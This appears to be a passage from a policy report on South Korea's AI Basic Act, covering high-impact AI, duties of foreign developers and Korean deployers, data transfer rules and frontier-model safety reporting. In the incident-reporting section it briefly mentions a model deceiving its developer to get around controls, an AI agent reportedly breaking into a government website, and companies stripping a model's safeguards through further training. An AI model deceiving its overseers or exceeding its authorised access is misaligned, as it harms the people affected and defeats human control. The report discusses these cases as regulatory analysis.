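The guideline's second sample reply, about bias, is weaker. The user asks whether the training data favoured certain groups. The company is supposed to look up the data's composition by race, sex and age, but the reply gives none of these figures. It mentions several hundred thousand records from Korea and abroad and says some groups may be underrepresented. A hospital could not tell from this whether the tool works as well for women as for men.

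The same technology can be much less risky in one setting than in another. The impact assessment guideline compares a system that detects danger signs in intensive care patients with a chatbot that answers patients' questions. Both recognise patterns and make predictions, but the main danger is a wrong diagnosis for the first and a leak of sensitive data for the second.

General chatbots are harder to classify because many Koreans probably ask ChatGPT or Claude about symptoms, and a bad answer could delay treatment. An ordinary chatbot is still probably not high-impact just because some people use it for medical advice. Providers do not generally offer these chatbots as medical devices, and the September draft of the ministry's guideline on high-impact status made the intended purpose part of the analysis, according to Bae, Kim & Lee. This argument would be much weaker for a version that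 the provider advertises to Korean clinics for diagnosis.

### Insurance, investing and managing staff

At the November seminar, Kang named three uses whose status is unclear: setting insurance premiums, automated investing and personnel decisions after hiring. Whether they count as high-impact depends on how far field (g) extends beyond its two examples. Kang wanted the law to define the covered tasks precisely enough for companies to predict whether a use is covered, but did not argue that all three should be high-impact (ZDNet Korea).

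Insurance pricing resembles loan screening because the AI evaluates a person and the result changes the terms of a contract. A premium the customer cannot afford has the same effect as a refusal, but a model that raises or lowers car insurance by a few thousand won hardly affects anyone's basic rights. Whether insurance pricing should count as high-impact probably depends on the type of insurance and the size of the price differences, so two insurers could use the same foreign model and have different duties.

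Automated investing fits the wording of field (g) less clearly than lending or employment decisions do, because an AI that trades shares evaluates the market rather than a person. But field (g) only requires a judgment that seriously affects an individual's rights, and a trading decision can affect the client's property. The impact assessment guideline gives the example of an AI that misreads a temporary market movement and sells a large amount of assets. This illustrates a threat to property rights but does not settle whether the product is in a listed field. A service that manages someone's entire retirement savings has a much stronger case for high-impact status than one that suggests a fund.

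Translation adds to the confusion over personnel decisions. CSET's English version of field (g) refers to "employment" assessments, which could include promotion and dismissal, but the Korean word, *chaeyong*, means hiring. Rhim's *Understanding South Korea's New AI Law* advises multinational employers that the definition may cover performance evaluation, promotion, pay and disciplinary systems. That may be right, since hiring is only an example and dismissal can affect a person at least as much as a rejected application. But foreign employers should not assume the Act names these uses.

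Jeon Jong-deok of the small Progressive Party and ten other members introduced a bill in the summer of 2026 that would expand the high-impact category. It would add AI that seriously affects decisions about job placement, task allocation and personnel management, according to 안. The bill covers employees and other people who provide labour, so it could apply to the software that assigns orders to delivery riders. Its supporters worry about excessive control of workers and job security.

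The bill would settle whether staff management is a listed field, but not how serious a system's effect must be for it to count as high-impact. A program that dismisses warehouse workers for low productivity would surely qualify. One that assigns the next customer call to one of two employees probably would not, unless its choices over many months determine their pay. Foreign vendors of personnel software would still have to examine each function separately.

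### Fixing the test in law or leaving it to guidance

Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, wants the criteria for a serious effect set out in the Act or another binding legal text rather than in a ministerial notice. People can reasonably disagree about what is serious, and Seon argues that companies need to be able to predict whether the rules apply to them (조).

The argument is convincing for a law enforced through corrective orders and fines. The ministry can rewrite a guideline at any time, and it revised this one after seven days. A foreign company that designed its product around the first version would have had no legal protection if the second had been stricter. Clearer rules would also help the people affected, because companies would find it harder to use vague wording to declare their own products harmless.

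The case for guidance is that the danger of an AI system depends on details that lawmakers cannot list in advance. If the Act made every AI tool used in recruitment high-impact, even one that only schedules interviews would need a risk management plan and a named supervisor. Companies could design products to stay just below a numerical limit. The ministry can also add examples much faster than the Assembly can amend the Act, which matters as companies find new uses for AI.

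At the same seminar, Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service urged caution about new AI rules in general. Jeong does not want the Assembly to regulate merely because it expects a problem, and would first assess what a rule would achieve and cost (ZDNet Korea). This is a reason to study insurance pricing or automated investing before adding them to the list, but a weaker objection to clarifying the existing test, since the uncertainty already burdens companies.

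A decree could combine most of the advantages of both approaches, because it is binding and the government can change it without a vote in the Assembly. The government could list particular insurance or personnel decisions in the decree and leave the guideline to cover how individual products are assessed. The ministry could also publish its Article 33 confirmations without the companies' names, so that other companies could compare their products with real decisions. This would not require a change in the law.

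## First half of 2026: who is responsible when a Korean company builds on a foreign model

Many Korean companies build services on models rented from foreign developers. If such a service counts as high-impact AI, Article 34 concerns both the developer and the Korean company, even though the developer has no direct contact with the people affected and the Korean company cannot examine the model's internals. In the first half of 2026, companies had to work out from the decree and the new guidelines what each of them was required to do.

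Suppose a Korean bank screens loan applications with a general-purpose model from an American developer. The bank's software sends each applicant's income, debts and job history to the model through a programming interface. The model returns a score and a few sentences explaining it. The bank automatically rejects applicants with low scores, and a loan officer reviews the rest.

This system is very probably high-impact, since field (g) of the Act's list includes loan screening. According to Park, the ministry's final guideline covers only certain loan reviews that AI significantly influences. Eichen adds that the guideline generally excludes systems where a person with real authority examines the AI's output and makes the decision. For decisions about individuals, how much the decision changes someone's rights and whether the harm can be undone are also relevant under the guideline. The bank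 could argue that its system was outside the category if a loan officer seriously examined every application, but that argument is hard to sustain when the system rejects applications automatically.

### The bank's disputed role

The American company is the developer, because it develops the AI and provides it to the bank. The borrower is an affected person. The bank is either a deployer or a user, and most of the other answers depend on which one it is.

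The ministry's guideline suggests that the bank is a "user". As Park describes it, a deployer offers people a product that performs an AI function, or an AI service for them to use. A company is not a deployer if it uses AI internally for its own business or sells results it produced with AI. On this reading, the bank sells loans and uses the AI as an internal tool.

| Party | If the bank is a user | If the bank is a deployer |
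|---|---|---|
| American developer | The only operator; owes the bank any duties that apply | Has the developer's share of the duties |
| Bank | No duties under Articles 31 to 36 | Must check whether the system is high-impact, tell borrowers about the AI, take its share of the Article 34 measures and try to assess the effect on basic rights |
| Borrower | Affected person, with only the general right to an explanation in Article 3 | Probably a user as well, and so entitled to notice, explanations and protection |

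The first reading can also give the developer duties it is badly placed to perform. Under the ministry's duties guideline, when a product's users are not the people it affects, operators should plan user protection with the affected people in mind. The guideline also recommends considering those people's opinions every three or six months. Park finds no basis for this in the Act, and an American developer would have little idea how to survey a Korean bank's rejected applicants.

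If the bank bought the system from a Korean reseller, the reseller would be a deployer even if it had not changed the system. Park objects that resellers are often start-ups, which would have to monitor the system and assess its effects for the benefit of a bank with much more bargaining power.

### Does the bank "provide" AI?

Kang Ji-won, the lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, raised this question at the November seminar, using the example of a lender that screens applicants with AI it built itself. The Act defines both developers and deployers as companies that *provide* something. The lender could argue that it is neither, because it provides customers with loans and keeps the AI inside the company. It would then have no duty to tell applicants that AI had assessed them. Kang did not claim that the Act exempts such lenders, but wanted the law clarified to rule this reading out (ZDNet Korea).

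The same argument applies to a rented model, because the definition of a deployer also requires it to provide an AI product or service. The Act's wording gives this argument some support, and the guideline gives it more. Before the Act took effect, *Debate intensifies ahead of AI basic Act implementation* (Lee, 2025) reported civil society groups' criticism that banks using AI for loans would count as users, with no duty to explain their decisions.

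There are good arguments that the Act still covers companies that use AI internally. Lenders and employers make most of the decisions that field (g) gives as examples. If internal use took them outside the Act, the field would mainly cover companies that sell screening software. Park also thinks that a court, which the guidelines do not bind, could more plausibly read "deployer" to mean the company that puts the AI to use, since lawmakers modeled the Act on the EU's law. Shin & Kim class the loan-screening firm as both a developer and a deployer, which supports the same reading, though their wording does not make clear whether the firm screens its own applicants or those of other lenders.

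The decree's exemption from notice and labelling for internal business doesn't settle whether a company that uses AI only internally is an operator. It suggests that such a company can be one, but it may exist for companies that are operators because of their other products. If a bank is an operator, it could still use the exemption to argue that loan screening is internal business and needs no notice.

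Korea's financial sector already had a better test in the *금융분야 AI 운영 가이드라인* (2021), a guideline on AI in finance. It applies to firms that use AI directly or indirectly for financial services, and excludes internal uses, such as managing employees or simple efficiency gains, only if they do not affect customers. That test plainly covers a bank's loan screening, regardless of who built the model or where it runs.

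A bank that follows the ministry's guideline faces little risk of action by the ministry for now, but other laws still apply to it. Under the Credit Information Act, borrowers can ask a lender whether it assessed them automatically, get an explanation, submit information in their favour and demand a new assessment. These rights narrow the gap Kang described, but only for borrowers who think to ask.

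### How the decree divides the work

If the bank is a deployer, it shares the Article 34 duties with the developer. The table applies Eichen's account of the decree and guidelines to the example.

| Duty | American developer | Bank | Can the bank adopt the developer's measures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Risks from design, data and training | Risks in actual lending, updated from complaints and incidents | Yes |
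| Explanation | Documents how the model works and what data trained it | Sets up and publishes a procedure for answering borrowers | Yes |
| User protection | Safe design, defences against attacks, testing | Tests in real use, handles complaints, objections and compensation | Yes |
| Human oversight | Builds stop functions and diagnostic tools, trains the bank | Has staff who can override the system or switch it off | No |
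| Records | Documents its own measures | Documents its own measures | No |

Published accounts contradict each other on how responsibility is divided. Min, writing about the draft of September 2025, said that a company using AI does not have to take separate measures if the developer has met its obligations. The Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large business groups, complained in October 2026 that the law places notice, labelling and risk management duties on both the developer and the company using the AI.

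The federation is right about the Act, because Article 34(1) addresses every AI business operator, a term that covers both developers and deployers. But Article 34(3) lets the decree treat equivalent measures as compliance, and the decree uses this power to give deployers an easier way to comply. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* explains that under the draft, a deployer counts as compliant if the developer has taken the measures and the deployer has not substantially changed the AI's functions. Min's statement is based on this provision.

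The shortcut covers only risk management, explanation and user protection, so Min's version is too broad. The bank still needs its own human oversight and records. Other articles also require it to check whether its system is high-impact and to tell borrowers about the AI. The federation's complaint is too broad as well, because under the ministry's interpretation only the company that provides the service to users has to give notice and label output.

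The guideline does not explain what adopting a developer's measures involves, so it is unclear how much work the shortcut saves. Eichen infers that a deployer has to build the measures into its own procedures and add whatever its particular use requires, which would be much more work than filing the developer's documents.

The shortcut would help a bank that bought a finished credit-scoring product whose developer had studied the risks of lending. It probably would not help the bank in the example, because a company that makes a general model is unlikely to have a plan for bias in Korean loan decisions that the bank could adopt. Using a general model for lending may also count as a substantial change, which would rule out the shortcut.

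Compliance with financial regulation does not seem to fill the gap. Park lists four areas in which the decree credits measures under other laws: digital medical products, nuclear facilities, self-driving cars and self-navigating ships.

### When the Korean company changes the model

Eichen reports that "developing" AI includes modifying it in a way that significantly affects its performance, so a deployer that does this is also a developer and has both sets of duties. A company that commissions a system from a contractor can also be the developer if it has enough control over the design. The bank could therefore be a developer even if none of its employees train models.

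The bank might fine-tune the model by training it further on ten years of its own repayment records. If this changes how well the model predicts defaults, the bank has probably become a developer. It then has to document the training data and test the altered model. The bank can describe its repayment records, but only the American company knows what went into the original training, so the documentation will have a large gap unless that company helps. Minor changes, such as asking the model to answer in a fixed format, should not make the bank a developer.

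The bank could instead download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the learned numbers that make it work, and run it on its own servers. Park notes that the guidelines still expect developers to give deployers information and training. But the developer of a model on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, usually does not know who has downloaded it and so cannot provide either. In practice, the bank has to do the testing and documentation itself, using whatever the developer has published.

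Putting a general model to a high-impact use is the most important change for foreign developers, because it can happen without their knowledge. According to Eichen, the test is how closely the new system still resembles the original, including whether its purpose has changed and whether the first developer could have foreseen the change. Under the guidance, for instance, a company becomes a developer when it integrates a general-purpose model into a high-impact system. The bank in the example has done this without altering the model itself.

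Park, by contrast, says neither the Act nor the guidelines explain how roles change when a system's purpose changes. The two accounts partly conflict. The guidance Eichen describes gives the bank a developer's duties, but it does not clearly release the American company from its own. Under the EU AI Act, a company that changes a general system's purpose to a high-risk one becomes its provider, and the original provider loses that status for the new system but normally still has to cooperate.

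The presidential AI committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) evidently considers the Korean position unsettled. In item 34 of its action plan, as Park summarises it, the committee tells the ministry to identify who is responsible after a major modification and to explicitly exclude general-purpose models from the high-impact category. It also calls for different duties for open-weight models where the company deploying them is identifiable.

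Until the rules change, the American company can argue that it supplies a general model and does not provide high-impact AI. That argument is reasonable if the bank decided on its own to use the model to assess borrowers, but much weaker if the company's sales staff pitched it for that purpose.

The bank can also repeat the internal-use argument here, because it does not share its fine-tuned model. If both arguments succeed, no operator has Article 34 duties for a system that decides who can borrow money. That would be hard to reconcile with lawmakers' decision to put lending on the list.

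### The federation's 19 proposals

The Federation of Korean Industries collected its members' complaints and sent the ministry 19 proposals, which it announced on 29 October 2026. *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (Busan Ilbo, 2026) describes the main ones.

The first concerns in-house AI. More companies now build AI for their own staff and share it with affiliates, but the Act does not clearly state whether this makes them operators. This is a particular problem for corporate groups because each affiliate is a separate legal person. A financial holding company that builds an assistant for its bank, card company and insurer may be providing AI to three other companies. The federation wants the law to distinguish in-house AI from services for outside customers, and to treat sharing within a group as internal use if the group meets security and management requirements.

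The federation wants in-house AI exempted from the operator duties only if it is not high-impact. The exemption would cover an assistant that summarises meetings, but a bank could not use it for loan screening, even if the system is internal. The proposal is therefore compatible with Kang's concern, and lawmakers could accommodate both by asking whether the AI seriously affects anyone outside the company.

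The federation also wants to divide duties by each company's role. It says a company that turns another firm's general office AI into a high-impact service should manage the risks. CCIA, the American trade group, made much the same request in 2025, asking the ministry to treat such a company as the developer. Korean deployers and American developers often want to shift duties onto each other, so their agreement here makes this change more likely.

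They may agree less about what information developers should share. Developers currently only have to make an effort to give deployers the material they need, and deployers say they struggle to get it. The federation proposes requiring developers to give their risk management, explanation and user protection measures to deployers. In return, operators of high-impact AI would no longer have to publish their measures on their websites, where trade secrets leave little to disclose anyway.

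This would be the most useful proposal for the bank. The bank could demand documents that it now has to negotiate for, and it would know what the developer had tested before it built on the model. A foreign developer would need a standard set of documents for Korean customers, but it could probably take much of this from its European paperwork. Borrowers would be worse off, because they would lose the public summary and gain no access to the documents that replaced it. The ministry could require the handover and still keep a short public notice, since the two are for different readers.

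Another proposal would narrow the definition of generative AI to systems intended to create content such as text, pictures or video. The federation fears that the present definition could cover systems that only calculate scores or probabilities, which would then need notices and labels. Under the proposal, a simple credit-scoring model would not need labels but would still require notice of high-impact AI. The bank's language model would still count as generative because it writes reasons as well as scores.

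For drug companies, the federation asks the ministry to confirm that research tools, including AI that predicts toxicity before clinical trials, are not high-impact. It wants a single contact point where companies can get the views of the health ministry and the drug safety regulator together. It also urges the science ministry to finish the overdue notice on high-impact AI and a second notice on the safety of high-performance AI, which the ministry published in draft in July.

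### What foreign providers' contracts promise

Because the developer's duty to share information is weak, the bank has to get what it needs by contract. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud and the Canadian developer Cohere agree service-level terms with business customers in Korea. According to *빅테크 AI, 기업 페널티 보장하고 개인은 방치하나* (Electronic Times, 2026), such terms set measurable targets for things like availability, response time and recovery time, with compensation or penalties if the provider misses them. The details vary by customer, plan and price.

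Consumers get much less. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer their paid consumer services "as is". Their terms don't guarantee that the services will work continuously or without errors, and give no right to compensation for outages.

Even the business terms cover a different problem from the Act. The bank may get some money back if the model is unavailable for an afternoon, but a model that systematically underrates divorced applicants can still meet every target for availability and speed. The bank therefore needs further clauses on documentation, testing, records and help with explanations. Eichen advises deployers to ask developers for their compliance documents early, and Shin & Kim recommend preparing standard contracts for outside AI suppliers.

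Contracts need a separate clause on model updates. Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service asks who should be responsible when a model works properly at delivery but is made defective by later training or an update (ZDNet Korea). A bank that uses a model through an API is especially exposed, because the developer can change the model on its own servers. The bank should insist on a fixed version, or on enough notice to repeat its tests before a new version replaces the old one. Jeong also wants each company to keep records that would let investigators reconstruct an accident.

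Providers' contracts restrict customers as well. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies prohibit customers from automating high-stakes credit decisions without human review. The bank's automatic rejections would break that rule even if no Korean law applied. Adding proper human review would meet OpenAI's requirement and could also take the system out of the high-impact category.

Park's view that a bank can protect itself by contract is plausible for one of Korea's largest banks, which has the lawyers and budget to negotiate. A small lender that signs up online will probably have to accept the provider's standard terms, and neither contract gives the borrower any rights.

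### Sending borrowers' data abroad

Each time the bank requests a score from the American model, it sends personal data out of Korea. Article 28-8 of the Personal Information Protection Act allows this only on certain grounds, including the person's separate consent. A company can also transfer data for outsourced processing that it needs to make or perform a contract with the person, if it discloses the transfer in its privacy policy or notifies the person directly. Other grounds include an approved certification of the recipient and a finding by the Personal Information Protection Commission that the destination protects data as well as Korea does. The commission made such a finding for the EU in September 2025.

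Outsourcing is probably the most convenient ground for the bank, but it applies only while the developer processes the data on the bank's behalf. If the developer also used loan applications to train its own models, it would be pursuing its own purposes, and the bank would need another ground, most likely consent. The common contractual promise not to train on business customers' data therefore matters legally. The standard terms of OpenAI and Anthropic exclude such training by default.

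The Chinese developer DeepSeek had trouble with the transfer rules a year before the AI Basic Act took effect. Its chatbot app became popular in Korea in January 2025, and the privacy commission asked how it handled users' data. On 15 February DeepSeek suspended new downloads in Korea, as the commission had recommended. People who already had the app could still use it, and the website stayed open.

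In April the commission announced that DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without their consent and without disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy. The prompts users typed into the chatbot went to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek stopped sending prompts there on 10 April, and the commission told it to delete those it had already transferred. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, appointed a representative in Korea and resumed downloads on 28 April.

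The suspension kept DeepSeek's app out of Korean app stores for about ten weeks. A suspension that long would cost most commercial services far more than the AI Basic Act's maximum fine. It applied to DeepSeek's own service, not its published models. A Korean company that runs DeepSeek's open weights on servers in Korea does not have to send any personal data to China.

From 11 September 2026, the commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its total revenue under the privacy law, up from 3 percent, in serious cases such as repeated violations within three years through intent or gross negligence, or harm to at least 10 million people. The law firm Hwawoo, in *금융회사 정보보호·개인정보 규제 변화* (2026), adds that companies must now notify people of a possible leak even before it is confirmed. The bank therefore needs its American supplier to report suspected breaches quickly. Hwawoo also expected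 the commission to begin a strict check in April 2026 of how financial firms handle resident registration numbers, Korea's national identity numbers. This gives the bank a strong reason to remove those numbers from anything it sends to the model.

### Network separation

Financial firms face another obstacle that can prevent them from using a foreign model at all. Since a series of cyberattacks in the early 2010s, Korea's financial regulators have required firms to separate their internal systems from the internet, which keeps those systems from connecting to a model on a server in the United States. The rules also require firms that process customers' credit data in the cloud to use systems located in Korea.

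In August 2024 the Financial Services Commission announced that it would relax network separation in stages. A firm can apply to have its use of generative AI designated an "innovative financial service", which exempts it from particular rules, initially for up to two years. The commission attaches security conditions. The first stage allowed firms to process pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and other identifying details. This suits market analysis better than loan screening, where the bank has to link each score back to a real applicant.

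In January 2026 the financial authorities proposed a standing exception for cloud-based software that firms use for internal work, so that firms would no longer need to apply each time. The exception would not cover software that processes customers' identity numbers or credit data. It could cover an assistant that helps bank employees draft reports, but the loan-screening system would still need its own exemption.

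These rules change which foreign models a bank is likely to choose. If a developer offers its model from a data centre in Korea, the bank can avoid sending data abroad, though it may still need an exemption to connect to the model. Running an open-weight model on the bank's own servers avoids both the transfer abroad and the outside connection, but then no supplier has agreed to explain the model, report its defects or help the bank answer a rejected borrower.

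## July 2026: safety duties for the largest models

Article 32 deals with high-performance AI models themselves, so it concerns a handful of very large developers, nearly all of them foreign. A Korean bank or app company that rents a foreign model has no say in how the developer trained it.

According to ZDNet Korea, an operator must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the AI's development and operation. It must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of both to the science minister. An American developer would have to decide early which dangers to test for, such as help with cyberattacks, and add safeguards where the tests find risks. After release, it would need staff who can restrict the model if something goes wrong. If it has no office in Korea, its domestic representative would send the results to the ministry. The largest developers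 already do much of this under their own safety policies.

Article 32 sets no level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model from release. A developer could find that its model gives hackers some help, add safeguards and launch in Korea the same day. If the ministry finds the safeguards inadequate, it must order improvements before it can fine the developer.

### The full test

Short accounts of the law often give training compute as the only condition. Cooley does so, and BSA's *Recommendations on Draft Notice to Implement Article 32 of AI Basic Act* (2026) is inconsistent: it lists three conditions but later treats any AI above the compute threshold as covered. According to ZDNet Korea, the decree requires all three:

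- The developer used at least 10^26 computing operations in total to train the AI.
- The AI uses the most advanced AI technology.
- The AI could have a widespread and serious effect on life, physical safety or basic rights.

In the Act, the Assembly defined this duty by compute alone and left the threshold to the decree. The government then narrowed the duty by adding the other two conditions. This favours developers, so they are unlikely to challenge it.

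Neither of the added conditions has a numerical threshold. "Most advanced" is also relative, so a model could meet that condition at launch but no longer meet it two years later, when newer models have overtaken it but millions of Koreans may still be using it. A general-purpose model that can write code and advise on chemistry is more likely to meet the condition on serious effects than one that only generates music. The Act also provides a confirmation procedure for high-impact AI but not for high-performance AI.

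### Estimating training compute

The threshold is a total number of operations. Min gives it in operations "per second", which would make it a speed far beyond that of any data centre.

The usual estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a model learns during training. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and for these the formula counts only the active ones. A model with 300 billion active parameters and 60 trillion training tokens just passes:

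6 × (3 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^13) = 1.08 × 10^26

With half as much data, the same model would come to 0.54 × 10^26 and fall well short.

Developers often keep both numbers secret, but outsiders can also estimate compute from the hardware. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second. A developer running 100,000 of them at 40 percent of top speed would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

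The formula covers only the main training run, in which the model learns from a large body of text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. This can take a lot of compute because the model has to generate many attempts. If the main run takes 0.7 × 10^26 operations and reinforcement learning takes another 0.4 × 10^26, the total exceeds the threshold even though the formula counts only the first figure and puts the model below it.

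Compute that a model uses to answer questions after training does not count toward the threshold. Many models solve harder problems if they can work on them for longer, so a developer could make a model more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, without bringing it closer to the threshold.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's answers, is another difficulty. The smaller model can acquire much of the larger one's ability with a fraction of the compute. It is unclear whether the compute used to train the larger model, or to generate its answers, would count towards the smaller model's total.

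### Which models pass

In September 2025 the ministry said that no model had reached 10^26 operations. In January 2026 the government still believed that no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria, according to Jie. It does not seem to have publicly revised that view or named any model since.

The September statement is hard to reconcile with outside estimates. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the threshold. The ministry may have been unwilling to rely on an estimate that the developer had not confirmed. Its January view is easier to defend, because the ministry could have decided that a model that met the compute threshold failed one of the other conditions. However, it did not explain its reasoning.

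By late 2026 the newest flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI very probably exceed the compute threshold. They are also among the most advanced in the world, and it would be hard to argue that a system with millions of Korean users could not have widespread effects. Article 32 will therefore probably apply to these developers, regardless of what the ministry said in January.

Korean models have been much smaller. SK Telecom's A.X K1, released around the start of 2026, has 33 billion active parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 2 × 10^24 operations, or one-fiftieth of the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model that CCIA used as an example in its trade complaint, comes to about 3.3 × 10^24, or one-thirtieth.

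### The draft notice

Article 32(3) leaves the details of the duties to a ministerial notice. The ministry published a draft for comment in July 2026 but had not adopted it by 29 October, when the Federation of Korean Industries asked it to settle the matter soon, according to Busan Ilbo. The notice would matter more than the one on high-impact AI, which the ministry can only recommend under the Act. BSA treats the July draft as binding.

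According to BSA's comments of 24 August, the draft places the duties on the developer of a covered AI and on any operator that turns another AI into a covered one through a "substantial modification". A Korean company that only sends requests to a foreign model therefore has no duties under Article 32.

The draft's compute count includes "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning", which presumably covers reinforcement learning too. Operators may leave out computation that made no substantial contribution to the AI's capabilities. That should exclude a failed training run that the developer discarded. It is less clear whether operators may leave out an experiment that taught the developer something useful but produced no part of the final model.

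BSA worries that ordinary customers could take on safety duties by fine-tuning models for their own purposes, as companies routinely do, because the draft does not define a substantial modification. If fine-tuning pushed a model over the threshold, the customer would have to assess risks from the original training, which it cannot inspect, while the original developer would have no duties under Article 32.

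The compute required makes this very unlikely. If the original model took 0.9 × 10^26 operations, the customer would have to add 10^25 to reach 10^26. That is about three times what DeepSeek needed to train V3 from scratch, and no bank fine-tunes a model on that scale.

The condition on serious effects poses the greater danger to customers. Suppose a foreign developer releases the weights of a model that is above the compute threshold but has strong safeguards, and the ministry accepts that the model is not covered. A Korean company then removes the safeguards with a small, inexpensive amount of further training and offers the result to the public. This could bring the model within Article 32. BSA proposes limiting such a company's duties to the risks its own modification creates, which would be a sensible way to handle this case.

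BSA also wants the ministry to confirm that the duties apply to models, which can underlie hundreds of applications, and not to the systems that companies build with them. That reading fits a test based on training compute, but Article 32 refers to AI systems. A notice could say that the developer needs to assess a model only once for all the products that use it, but replacing the word "system" would probably require amending the Act.

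Finally, BSA asked the ministry to defer the notice because a working group on improving the Act, which includes BSA, was still discussing Article 32. The group is expected to consider whether compute is still a good criterion and who should have the duties. BSA argues that companies could waste money preparing for rules that soon change. The Korean federation complains instead that companies cannot prepare without a final notice. The ministry could partly satisfy both by adopting the less controversial parts, such as how to count compute, and delaying the rest.

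### Reporting incidents

The draft requires three reports on each safety incident:

| Report | Deadline | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 24 hours after the operator becomes aware of the incident | That an incident has occurred |
| Initial response | 7 days after the first report | What the operator has done so far |
| Results | 15 days after the first report | Cause, scale of harm, follow-up measures, removal of remaining risk, plan to prevent a repeat |

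A developer that learns of an incident at noon on 1 March would have until noon on 2 March to file the first report. If it filed at that deadline, the second report would be due on 9 March and the last on 17 March.

BSA considers 15 days too short to find the cause of a complicated failure and would require the final report "as soon as practicable". It would be better to set a fixed date for an interim report and allow more time for the final one, since a company with no deadline can delay finding an embarrassing cause. Companies in Korea already have 24 hours to report cyber intrusions under the Network Act, so the 24-hour limit is not unusual there. The draft should still state whether the 24 hours start when a company suspects an incident or when it confirms one. BSA wants them to start at confirmation, which would give a company a reason to investigate slowly.

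The definition of an incident is a bigger problem than the deadlines. Under the draft, an incident is a malfunction or similar failure that turns a risk to life, body or basic rights into actual harm, or that seriously harms public safety. Basic rights under the Korean constitution include privacy, property and honour. If a covered chatbot falsely tells one user that a neighbour is a thief, the developer could, on a literal reading, have to report it within a day. BSA reasonably wants the ministry to list specific harms, such as death, serious injury and major damage to property.

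But the definition may also leave out some serious events. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, the model may be doing exactly what it was asked to do, so the event may not count as a malfunction. The draft also seems to require that harm has already occurred. California's law, by contrast, covers one kind of warning sign, a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

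ZDNet Korea reports that OpenAI told the Australian government in September 2026 that an AI agent had broken into a government website. The government considered the information insufficient and later announced plans for mandatory incident reports. Under the Korean draft, OpenAI would have to report a similar break-in at a Korean ministry's website if the agent exposed citizens' personal data. If the agent entered the site but took nothing, the duty to report would depend on whether the intrusion counted as serious harm to public safety.

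A developer could also question whether the Act permits this reporting rule. Article 32 requires developers to have a system for responding to incidents and to submit results, but it does not mention reports of individual incidents, and a notice is binding only within the limits of what the Act delegates. The ministry could reasonably answer that a report can be part of responding to an incident, but expressly authorizing these reports in the Act would remove the doubt.

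### The AI Safety Institute

The ministry can draw on the Korean AI Safety Institute for technical advice. Lee notes that the institute opened in November 2024, before the Assembly passed the Act. Article 12 now gives it a legal basis. Its tasks include research on risks and test methods, international cooperation, and support for safety work under Article 32. Developers submit their results to the ministry, because the institute is not a regulator and cannot demand access to a model or stop a release.

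As part of its work explaining foreign rules to Korean developers, the institute published a Korean guide to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2026. The institute's *EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간* (2026) explains that the code is voluntary, but that developers who don't use it may find it harder to prove they comply with the EU AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, the EU's term for the most powerful general-purpose models.

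The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, warned in ZDNet Korea in November 2026 that people who never use AI can also become its victims, and said the public needs somewhere to take new worries about it.

The American and British institutes have agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let them test models before release. The Korean institute does not appear to have announced a comparable agreement with any foreign developer. Without one, it can test a foreign model only after release or if the developer volunteers. The ministry would therefore have to judge a developer's safety results largely on the developer's own evidence.

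Money is another limit, since the ministry plans to spend less than 30 billion won on AI safety and trust in 2027, against more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure, according to 박's *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (2026). Edaily's *‘국가 AI 안전 마스터플랜’ 속도…민관협의체 10월 본격 가동* (2026) reports that the ministry has begun work on a national AI safety plan and set up a working group with the private sector for it.

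### Frontier rules in Europe and the United States

According to Jie, Korean officials described Article 32 as the world's first legal safety duties for frontier AI. However, the EU's duties for such models had applied since August 2025, and California's law took effect three weeks before Korea's. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and 김 (2026) reports in *"중대 사고 시 72시간 내 보고"…美 뉴욕, 첨단 AI 기업 감독 본격화* that the state has begun preparing to supervise companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

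| | Korea | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At least 10^26 | Above 10^25, systemic risk presumed | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Other conditions | Most advanced technology; possible widespread and serious effects | Developer can contest the presumption | Strictest duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | More than $500 million in annual revenue |
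| First incident report | 24 hours (draft) | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 30 million won (about $20,000) | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million; $3 million for repeat violations |

Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets out the duties for the largest models. BSA instead compares the Korean deadlines with Article 73, which covers high-risk systems such as hiring software. BSA is still right that 24 hours is shorter than the EU's usual deadlines, though the code allows only two days for serious damage to critical infrastructure.

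The European rules also have much stronger enforcement. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). Korea's grace period is still running, and its maximum fine is one-fiftieth of California's. A developer that already prepares risk assessments for the EU and publishes a safety framework in California will have most of the material it needs for Korea. Korea mainly adds a shorter deadline and another authority to inform.

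### Is 10^26 too high?

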